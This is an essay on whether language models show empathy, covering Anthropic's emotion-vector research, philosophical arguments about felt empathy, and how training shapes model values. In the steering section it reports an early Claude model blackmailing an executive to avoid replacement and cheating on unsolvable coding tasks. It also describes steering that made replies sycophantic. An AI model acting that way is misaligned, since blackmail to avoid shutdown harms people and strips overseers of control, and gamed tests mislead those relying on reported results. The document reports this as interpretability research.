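A story from which the word "guilty" is banned can still contain the words that usually surround it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much could be inferred from those other words alone. He used static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, and represented each story by averaging the lists for all its words. Averaging discards word order, so "I shouted at her" and "she shouted at me" get nearly the same result.

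Barenholtz didn't have Anthropic's stories, so he used 709 that a smaller model had written from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions. The averaged word embeddings identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, depending on the set of embeddings, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Using only the embedding of each emotion word, he still got 28% to 33%. With human-written Reddit comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym made almost no difference.

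A vector that activates on a sad story is weak evidence of understanding, because a method that ignores word order can often recognise a sad story too. Anthropic had made a similar point about how its vectors were arranged. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the vectors varied mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, as emotions do in psychological studies of people. The researchers didn't find this surprising, and expected that simple word embeddings might produce a similar arrangement.

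Barenholtz accepts that his method can't explain two other kinds of result, those from steering and those from prompts that change a quantity but keep the wording nearly constant. He thinks evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from these results.

### Changing a fact and keeping the words

In one of these prompts, a user says they have just taken a dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. According to Anthropic, as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Almost nothing but the number changes between versions of the prompt, so an average of the words would barely change.

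In another version, the user feels great because the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more of the drug. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 mg with one of 8,000 mg. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg. The model had apparently worked out the danger by combining the number with the drug and the rest of the message.

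The model learned from text that 8,000 mg of paracetamol is dangerous, but most people learned it from text too, so the objection that this is "only association" is much weaker. An association that combines a drug, a dose and a request for more, and then changes how the model prepares its reply, amounts to much of what people mean by grasping a situation.

But the user felt wonderful, so the vector tracked how alarming the situation was rather than how the user felt. A friend would need to notice both the danger and the feeling, and would probably start by asking when the user had taken the pills.

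In another Anthropic test, a user said that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the difference between the two versions persisted through the description of the party, and the "happy" vector was much more active just before the reply if the marriage had been good. In a further test, users said they were not feeling a particular emotion. The early layers still responded to the emotion word, but the later layers reduced that response almost to zero.

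The researchers also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred to one of them, with a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This matters for the hospital message, where the mother may be frightened and the writer may feel guilty. A model that represented only general unhappiness could not match the right reassurance to each person.

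There is similar evidence for beliefs. Anthropic cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who could read a story character's beliefs from a model's internal activity. Altering that activity changed the model's performance on tests of reasoning about other minds.

These experiments used small sets of prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose, so they show that a model can respond to such changes, but not how reliably. They are still better evidence than the test scores, because the model wasn't choosing an emotion from a list.

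### The "loving" vector before a reply

A vector that is active while the model reads a message might reflect the user's emotion or the tone of the coming reply. To find out which, Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. In one, a user complains that the last answer was useless. In another, a user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they aren't serious.

The researchers compared the vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins. The two sets of values were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The values at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59). So the tone seems to be set before the model writes its first word, and not simply copied from the user.

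The "loving" vector rose at this point in all eight conversations. It became active before the reply when a user said that everything was terrible, but also when a user mentioned a boring sales report and when another had just learned that honey never spoils. The last two messages didn't call for comfort, so the rise looks more like default warmth than a response to distress. Anthropic also concludes that the model prepares a caring reply whatever the user's emotion.

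### Steering with emotion vectors

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers steered the model with them. A steering strength of 0.05 pushes the model's internal activity in the direction of the emotion by 5% of that activity's typical size. A negative strength pushes it in the opposite direction.

Some of the effects were large. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. On programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and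 about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it.

In one of the cheating examples, the researchers had added desperation, but the text showed no obvious sign of it. If a state can change what a model does without appearing in its language, then empathetic wording alone is a poor guide to what produced it.

The model's preferences also shifted in the expected direction. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

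The experiments on sycophancy and harshness are more relevant to comforting people. They used conversations in which a model can hold its position or give in to the user. Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

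In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters.

| Steering | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| None | Explains coincidence and selective memory, suggests sealing a dated painting as a test, and says the fear is worth addressing |
| Towards "loving" | Calls the paintings a gift and suggests painting joy and healing instead |
| Away from "loving" | Raises much the same doubts more bluntly and doesn't mention the fear |
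| Away from "calm" | Swears, announces a mental breakdown, and tells the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist at once |

The "loving" reply isn't generic, since it addresses the flood, the painting and the fear of causing harm. A reader might find it the most empathetic of the four, and it would score well for emotional reactions. But it treats the user's belief as true, so it leaves the cause of the fear in place. To help this person, a model has to take into account that the user believes the paintings are prophetic, that they aren't, and that the fear depends on the belief. The unsteered reply comes closer to doing this, so increasing the "loving" vector made the reply warmer but less accurate about the user's situation.

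The unsteered reply contained both doubt and some kindness, so the trade-off was not total. Anthropic suggests training models to disagree warmly, as a trusted adviser would.

### What comes from pretraining

The vectors seem to come mostly from pretraining. When the researchers built vectors from conversations between a human and an AI assistant, one set represented the emotions of whoever was speaking, and another represented the emotions of the other participant. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference, so the model represented its own character's emotions the same way it represented any other speaker's, as a model trained on novels and forum threads might.

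Post-training affected when the vectors became active. The researchers ran the same prompts through the base model and the finished one, and compared how active the vectors were just before the reply. The overall patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. The finished model had more activity for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and less for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful".

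In one prompt, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both the base model and the post-trained model. The base model replied that it was honoured by the user's trust, then raised a concern about isolation. The post-trained model, whose "weary" and "gloomy" vectors were more active, opened with the concern and called the isolation a warning sign. Both models raised the problem, and post-training mainly made the reply more direct.

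The shift was also nearly the same for neutral and difficult prompts (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Post-training seems to have made the assistant more sober in general, rather than teaching it which situations call for sobriety.

This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. Anthropic has some evidence for that, but didn't check whether the vectors' directions had changed.

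### Results from other models

Other researchers have found similar structures in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions, so their results don't rely on stories written by the model under study. They found that the internal arrangement of emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B resembled human ratings of pleasantness and intensity. The resemblance was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. They found a similar structure in the larger LLaMA-3-70B.

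However, when Choi and Weber asked the two smaller models to name the emotion in a comment, Gemma's answer matched the human label only about 19% of the time and Mistral's about 14%. With 28 possible labels, that is better than guessing but still poor. A model can therefore have a well-organised representation of the emotions and still often misidentify what a particular person feels. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, since a short comment can express both annoyance and disappointment.

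In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) tried steering in nine small models. According to an independent classifier, the emotion of the text changed as intended in 37 of 40 cases. But unlike Claude, none of the models Jeong examined represented happiness and sadness as opposite directions. The vectors for the two emotions always pointed partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.32. Jeong notes that small models tend to give nearly everything similar directions, which could hide a real opposition.

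One of the nine was GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. When Jeong steered it from aggression towards calm, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 between two neighbouring steering strengths. GPT-2 can barely hold a conversation, so its response to steering is weak evidence of whether it understands anyone. The dose and marriage tests matter more here, because steering shows that a direction controls emotional tone but not that the model would choose the right tone for a particular person.

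Those tests come from one company studying its own model. Outsiders can't repeat them on Claude because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's internal numbers or the full set of stories. Claude also wrote the stories, so the "guilty" vector reflects Claude's idea of how guilty people behave in a paragraph of fiction. The researchers checked ten stories by hand for each of thirty emotions and found the intended emotion in them. But such stories may rarely include people who show guilt by being brusque or bringing food.

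The vectors also represent concepts of emotions, which a model needs to write about anyone's feelings, even an invented character's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". Anthropic likewise says its results don't show that the model feels anything.

The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than keeping a steady record of one person's mood. The model can draw on earlier parts of the conversation when needed. The researchers looked for a more lasting signal by building a classifier from dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting record may still exist in a form that this method misses.

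### Understanding behind a template

Models could console people uniformly and still be able to tell a safe dose from a dangerous one, or a good marriage from a bad one, because the template describes the order of comforting tactics, not their content. A model could work out that the writer of the hospital message feels guilty, mention the guilt in its paraphrase, and still paraphrase, validate and advise in the usual order. Preference training could produce this pattern because it rewards the form that most labellers like, whatever the model has worked out about the person.

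Some of the internal evidence fits the view that a reply's warm manner is partly independent of the person's situation. The "loving" vector rose before every reply, even the one about honey, and post-training shifted the emotional tone in much the same way for neutral and difficult prompts. So the warmth may come largely from habit, while the details depend on what the model has registered. A model could write "what you're feeling is completely valid" from habit alone, but to write "One bad phone call doesn't cancel the years before it", it would have to register the phone call and the shouting, and have some idea of why they hurt.

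The evidence as a whole supports the view that models have a limited kind of cognitive empathy. They can work out what someone in a described situation would probably feel, keep different people's feelings apart, and use these inferences when they write. The evidence is good for simple situations in English text, and it doesn't depend on high ratings or on test questions that the models may have seen.

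The evidence that models understand a particular person is much weaker. Most of the tests have conventional right answers, which a model trained on a vast amount of human writing should be good at giving. The writer of the hospital message may be angry rather than guilty, perhaps because her mother started the argument, as she always does. Even a perfect reader couldn't tell this from the message and would have to ask, but the models in the template study rarely asked anything.

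Researchers could test the link more directly by suppressing the "guilty" vector while a model reads the hospital message, to see whether the reply stops addressing guilt. If the model still offered the same reassurance about the phone call, that reassurance would not depend on the vector.

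## Is it empathy if nothing is felt?

Models seem to have a limited kind of cognitive empathy, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether that is enough if the program feels nothing. They disagree partly about what "empathy" means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI system could plausibly meet this definition, and requiring it to feel something sets a higher standard. The more important disagreement is about what people lose, if anything, when they take comfort from something that doesn't feel for them.

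Suppose the mother in the hospital message dies. Her daughter writes to a bereavement charity late at night and gets a reply signed "Ruth": "I'm so sorry about your mum. I had a lump in my throat when I read about the phone call. One bad phone call doesn't cancel the years before it." She reads it several times and manages to sleep. A month later, she learns that Ruth doesn't exist and that a language model wrote the reply.

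### An obstacle in principle

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". The paper limits this argument to medical care and accepts that AI may become good at cognitive empathy.

They start with how empathy helps patients. A patient may mention anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if the doctor responds to the anxiety. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust doctors who seem genuinely worried by worrying news. People with cancer cope better if they felt the doctor empathised with them when discussing their diagnosis.

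Montemayor and colleagues define clinical empathy as using one's own emotions to imagine what a moment feels like to a particular patient. The doctor's feelings shift with the patient's, and this "resonance" draws the doctor's attention to what matters. In their view, a machine can only apply general rules to a patient's data. Because it has no intention to help, it can pick out what matters to the patient only by accident.

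A simpler argument is that empathy requires feeling and machines feel nothing. *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, a philosopher's article in The Conversation, defines empathy as including what it is like to experience the other person's emotion and concludes that artificial systems can't meet this condition.

Montemayor and colleagues say they don't rely on that premise. They argue that giving empathy requires attention to the other person and a motive to help, not any special felt quality of experience ("qualia"), and that attending to one's own feelings can even get in the way. They therefore think their objection would apply even to a conscious machine.

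The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about accidents, which is less convincing now than when the paper appeared, before ChatGPT. A model that responds differently when a drug dose becomes dangerous isn't getting it right by luck. Montemayor and colleagues could answer that a smoke alarm also responds reliably to fire without wanting to save anyone. That is fair, but then the obstacle is the missing motive, and they mostly assert that AI systems lack one rather than show that no machine could have one. Elsewhere in the paper, they tie empathy to conscious experience and biology, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that qualia don't matter.

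The medical benefits they describe depend on the patient perceiving empathy, and the daughter did perceive it, so their evidence doesn't show that Ruth's reply failed to help her that night. They object to such replies on ethical grounds. They call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy because it triggers a social response to someone who isn't there.

### What the effort shows

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, a 2023 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the psychologist Anat Perry tries to explain why people value AI's replies less once they know that an AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), who disagree with her, summarize her two explanations in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* The first is that people who know the words came from an AI can't feel that anyone is sharing their pain. The second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so receiving it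 shows people that they matter to someone, while a reply that took no effort doesn't show them this.

Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), including Perry, add in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* that people choose whom to empathise with. They often avoid empathising when they can and tend to save it for those close to them, while a chatbot would respond with the same enthusiasm to anyone. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) argues that people value empathy as a sign of how someone will treat them in future, since a person who makes an effort once will probably do so again.

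This explains what the daughter loses when she finds out. She thought a stranger had read about the phone call at midnight and stopped to think about it. The sentence about the years before the call is as true as before, but it no longer shows that anyone thought she was worth the trouble.

Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doesn't recognise it as genuine. But Perry could use this example to support her own view. If what matters is actual concern, the child receives it without noticing, whereas the daughter never did, even while she felt comforted.

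Tagesson and Stenseke also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more willing to hug someone from another group. They doubt that the people being hugged would think less of the hug if they knew this. They are probably right, though a hug still takes some time and attention, unlike a chatbot's reply. A better counterexample is a friend who finds kindness easy. Nobody thinks less of her for it, which suggests that effort is evidence of caring rather than what makes it valuable. If so, Perry has shown that a generated reply lacks the usual evidence of care, but she needs a separate argument to show that there is no care behind it.

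Tagesson and Stenseke suggest that a program might come to seem genuine if it were tuned to one person and responded more to that person than to anyone else. It might, but if the company tunes a copy for every subscriber in the same way, subscribers can't learn much about themselves from being their copy's favourite.

The daughter might also never find out about Ruth. A 2024 letter by Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, including Perry and all three people who wrote the healthcare paper, raises this kind of case in its title, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* Landes and Everett cite it in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* to support their claim that present-day AI neither understands nor shares people's feelings. If only the daughter's experience counts, she loses nothing unless she finds out. If it also matters whether someone really cared, she lost something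 on the first night, even if she never finds out. People who would want to know that a friend had been pretending for years already hold something like the second view.

### Setting the question aside

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what recipients gain from AI's empathetic wording and leaves aside whether AI can empathise. The researchers argue that such wording can make people feel understood and cared for, and that AI could give more people this experience. ChatGPT doesn't get tired, and it didn't seem to avoid strangers or favour one ethnic or religious group over another. However, the evidence for its impartiality is weak because it comes from the researchers' own informal tests.

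Some compare the experience of receiving empathy from a chatbot to fiction, since people can become absorbed in a television character they know is invented. Some users describe something similar. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants called chatbots' empathy "programmed", but one said you can "fake yourself into believing" in it for comfort. A 20-year-old man in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said ChatGPT had responded like someone who cared about his father's death, although he didn't feel that a real human was behind the messages. Other people can't or don't want to do this. A participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* said, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying."

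The daughter had no chance to decide whether to go along with the fiction, because nobody told her there was one. Inzlicht and colleagues call using empathic AI without disclosure "dishonest and manipulative", so they would object to what the charity did, even though they praise the technology. If the replies were clearly labelled as AI, they would want to know whether the replies helped people, including in the long run. They worry, for instance, that people who get used to a listener that never tires may become less satisfied with their friends.

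In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares AI empathy to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using it. A sugar pill can relieve pain, but a doctor who presents it as a drug misleads the patient. The comparison fits Ruth's reply well but a labelled chatbot less well, because a doctor who tells the patient the pill is sugar isn't misleading anyone.

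### False, deceptive, or missing something

Perry and Inzlicht have since co-written a review of the research, which the Association for Psychological Science discusses. So the two sides can agree about much of the evidence and still disagree about what it means. People who object to Ruth's reply might mean that it is false, that it is deceptive, or that it lacks something valuable. To see which of these objections are specific to machines, suppose a nurse was with the daughter when her mother died. The nurse, at the end of a twelve-hour shift, said "I'm so sorry for your loss", as she had many times before, and felt only tired.

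"I had a lump in my throat" is false whatever one thinks about machine consciousness, because a language model has no throat. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues call AI replies that seem to share an experience "untruthful", and in Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you*, Perry says a chatbot that claims to feel someone's pain is "just faking it". But the sentence about the phone call doesn't depend on the writer's feelings, and "I'm so sorry" is partly a convention, for the nurse as much as for the model. If the nurse had said she was heartbroken, that would have been false too. The charity could delete the sentence about the lump, and the reply might lose little, because in an experiment that Harvard D3 summarises, the AI label hardly affected ratings of replies that focused on understanding.

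The charity is mainly responsible for the deception. It let the daughter believe a person had read her message, and the invented name made this worse. The charge of deception is much weaker against the nurse. She may have hidden her tiredness, but the daughter knew who was speaking to her, and most people know that nurses have stock phrases.

Montemayor and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough. They would accept a program presented as a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their emotions, but they object to calling such feedback empathy, even when patients know it comes from AI. They fear that health systems short of money would use the word to lower people's expectations of human care. Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines with an emotional façade, according to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026). Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine and still wanted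 privacy while using it, so a label may not stop people from responding socially. But people also cry at films they know are fiction, so a social response doesn't prove deception.

The complaint that something valuable is missing is harder to assess, because the nurse's words lack feeling too. If feeling at that moment were all that mattered, her condolence would be no better than Ruth's. Most people would probably still value it more, and Perry's argument gives a reason. The nurse stayed to talk when she could have gone home, which took more effort because she was tired. Montemayor and colleagues can add that people who choose to pay attention often start to feel something. *Why care resists coding* points to another difference, that AI systems lack "role-based answerability". If the nurse says something cruel, the daughter can complain, and the nurse will have to answer for it.

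However, these differences depend on how the nurse works. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* reports that empathy can decline during medical training and warns that time pressure can turn human connection into just another task. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames health systems that "prevent humans from being human". A nurse who recites the phrase on her way out, without looking at the daughter, gives her little more than a card would.

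Landes and Everett oppose using such failures to argue that AI empathy is better than nothing. They think that argument treats empathy as a product that companies can sell, and they would prefer to use AI to train people. Their objection is a good reason for a hospital not to replace its nurses, but it doesn't help someone who has nobody to call at two in the morning.

There may be some human care behind Ruth's sentence. Thornton describes what users receive as "a synthesis of human empathy", because models learn from people who consoled each other. Many of those people meant what they wrote, but they were writing to someone else and didn't know about this phone call.

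### A character who cares

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggested another way to think about Ruth in their 2023 paper *Role play with large language models*. They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that what it says about itself is part of the role. The persona selection model is a later version of this idea.

If the daughter had asked whether Ruth had lost her own mother, the model's answer might have been yes in one run of the conversation and no in another, since either suits a kind volunteer. Neither answer would have described the model's past. On this view, "I had a lump in my throat" is a line that suits the character, and there is no need to suppose the model was trying to lie.

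The role-play view doesn't clear the model of the charge of deception. A theatre audience knows it is watching a play, but an actor who came to the mother's funeral posing as her old friend would deceive the family. The view also doesn't settle whether the model feels anything. Human actors have their own feelings on stage, and their lines don't reliably reveal them. The performance also has real effects. The daughter did sleep, and bad advice from a character can do as much harm as bad advice from a person.

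### What depends on whether models feel

We don't know whether language models have experiences, and what they write about themselves can't settle it. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one bot complained about its "embarrassing" forgetfulness and others debated freedom. He notes that it is tempting to see an inner life in such text. Human writing is full of similar complaints, so a model could learn to produce them whether or not it felt anything. Emotion vectors don't settle whether models have experiences either.

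Several of the conclusions about Ruth's reply don't depend on the answer.

| Conclusion | Would it change if models turned out to have feelings? |
| --- | --- |
| The charity deceived the daughter | No, because there would still be no Ruth |
| AI replies can comfort people (Inzlicht and colleagues) | No, because this depends on the effect on the recipient |
| An effortless reply doesn't show that the recipient matters (Perry in 2023, as Tagesson and Stenseke quote her) | Probably not, because the model could still answer everyone at almost no cost |
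| Nobody shares the recipient's pain (Perry in 2023, as Tagesson and Stenseke quote her) | Possibly |
| AI can't meet a definition of empathy that requires feeling (The Conversation) | Possibly |
| AI can't provide clinical empathy (Montemayor and colleagues) | They say no, though some of their premises refer to conscious experience |

The answers marked "possibly" would require evidence that models feel something and that the feeling is a response to the daughter's grief. The nurse's tiredness while she offered her condolences was a feeling, but it wasn't a response to that grief.

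## How far do a model's values match those of the people who trained it?

A model's replies reflect priorities, whether or not it feels anything. After the hospital message, the condolence is meant to soothe the daughter's guilt, while the question about the shouting treats that guilt as a reason to ring the ward. Choosing between them is partly a value judgement, and the model learned to make it from many people who never met and would not all have agreed.

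A model's values here are the positions and priorities its replies express. They can match its trainers' values in some respects and not in others. A model might follow its developer's policy on white lies and a freelancer's taste in condolences, and still express political opinions that neither holds.

### Text, labellers and users

Developers first choose which text to collect. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only those whose links had earned at least three points of "karma", the site's measure of approval. Reddit's users unknowingly helped choose the model's training text. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered web pages automatically, favouring those that resembled text it already considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter and tried it on American high school newspapers.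 It favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

The best-known account of labelling is still the paper by Ouyang and colleagues (2022) on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly by how often they agreed with its researchers in a screening test. It gave them written instructions to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This last instruction shows how a company's idea of good manners can reach a model through other people's judgement, though we can't assume that one sentence gave later chatbots their customer service voice.

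The instructions still left room for personal judgement. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one person judged each comparison. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary demographic survey, roughly a fifth were Filipino, another fifth were Bangladeshi, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model towards the preferences of the labellers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than towards human values in general.

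Users get hardly any instructions on how to rate responses. In 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and later said the ratings had contributed to a version that flattered people.

### What the companies' rules ask for

Developers also write their values down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published it in January and list "several Claude models" among the authors. At least one model had already been trained on the document by then. Willison (2026) reports that a user, Richard Weiss, had got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed its use in training. This is unusually direct evidence that a model was trained on its developer's written rules, though a model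 that can recite a rule doesn't necessarily follow it.

Anthropic wants Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as what the user asks for. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic avoids a simple rule such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. As in the persona selection account, its concern is that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help might conclude that it is the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

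Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than most people are with their friends. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying that it loves a present it dislikes. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It could say that some things are clear in hindsight that weren't clear at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared.

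This advice is kind, and it would also work for the hospital message, where Claude could not promise that the mother has forgotten the phone call. But the suggested answer about the pet depends on choosing what to emphasise, and Anthropic lists selective emphasis among the ways of deceiving someone. If the honest answer is "yes, a vet would have caught it in March", the suggested one might give a grieving owner the wrong impression. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge when framing is compassionate and when it is misleading.

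The rule against white lies also shows that Anthropic doesn't always want Claude to match its trainers perfectly. Anthropic notes that many people think such lies are fine, and presumably many forum posters and labellers agree. It adds that it doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's own flaws and mistakes. So Anthropic would count it as a success if Claude turned out to be more honest than the average person who trained it.

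OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is instead written mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have contributed text, and anyone at the company can propose changes. When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version, it described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". It also said, as quoted by The Decoder, that it wanted a model to act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

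OpenAI's Model Spec makes warmth easier to override than honesty. The model can adjust its tone to the context without being asked, so a user who writes curtly may get a curt answer. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override them, because OpenAI wants people to be able to see when the factual stance of a reply has changed.

The two companies also disagree about where good conduct should come from. Anthropic wants Claude to help people because it cares about them. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models shouldn't pursue it on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. Both companies could approve the same reply to the hospital message for different reasons.

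A company that builds a product on Claude can add its own rules, such as not discussing emotionally difficult topics even if a user wants to. A customer who mentions her mother may then get a polite change of subject, which reflects neither her values nor Anthropic's usual ones.

### What opinion surveys found

The first large measurements of the match used opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and compared the answers with those of 60 groups in the United States. For each question, they calculated how far one set of answers would have to shift to become the other:

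representativeness = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers / largest possible distance)

Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 on a question with two options, and a model always gives the majority's answer. Then 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the public's split, so it scores 0.6. The model agrees with most people, but its answers never reflect the view of the other 40%.

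None of the models matched the US population well. The typical gap was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models trained on human feedback had moved towards liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that this roughly matched what OpenAI had reported about its labellers. This suggests that the labellers' views may have caused the shift, but the same models also differed in their example replies and in the company's instructions, so the survey couldn't show which of these was the cause.

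The models in that study are long out of date, and later research has questioned its method. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers changed depending on how the researchers forced them to choose an option, and changed again when the models could answer freely. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that large models answered fairly consistently across rewordings and translations of a question, though less so on controversial subjects. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue that current tests of models' cultural values are unreliable.

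A model's survey answers may not predict how it replies to users, even if those answers are perfectly stable. Someone who writes to a model about her mother doesn't give it four answers to choose from, and a model that chooses "honesty is more important than kindness" in a survey may still tell her that she did nothing wrong. More recent studies therefore tend to analyse free-form replies or examine the training process.

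### Which stage of training sets the values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training to see when their positions changed. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Averaging the judgements gave three probabilities per topic. The researchers then measured the drift in each:

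drift = probability of the stance after training − probability before

Researchers trained four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on one of two sets of example replies. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. Neither dataset was made to teach opinions, but training on either one changed how the smaller Llama model answered questions about immigration. After training on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, its support for immigration rose by 0.15, while its neutrality barely changed (0.01).

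The models picked up the stance of their training examples. In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides. If so, a Llama model that a university researcher trains on WildChat picks up caution that OpenAI built into a different model for its own reasons.

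Preference training usually changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular sets of comparisons and describe the resulting drift as minimal. That description is fair for abortion, where no probability moved by more than 0.13, but less so for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the comparisons they examined, in which the preferred and rejected replies mostly took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. A labeller choosing between two condolences may therefore teach the model a lot about how to sound but almost nothing about what position to take on immigration, so an assistant's manner and opinions can come from different people.

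Bhatia and colleagues tested whether preference training could change a model's opinions. They had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then rewarded one side. Direct preference optimization raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization, which uses a separate reward model and penalizes moving away from the starting model, didn't raise it. Both methods used the same preferences, so an engineer's choice of algorithm can determine whether the labellers' views have any effect.

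A test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests the same is true of much larger models. The team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished products. The two versions had very similar scores on tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas. The researchers present this as an informal result and don't extend it to other companies' models. The tests also weren't designed to measure warmth, so they provide little evidence about it.

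### What the base model contributes

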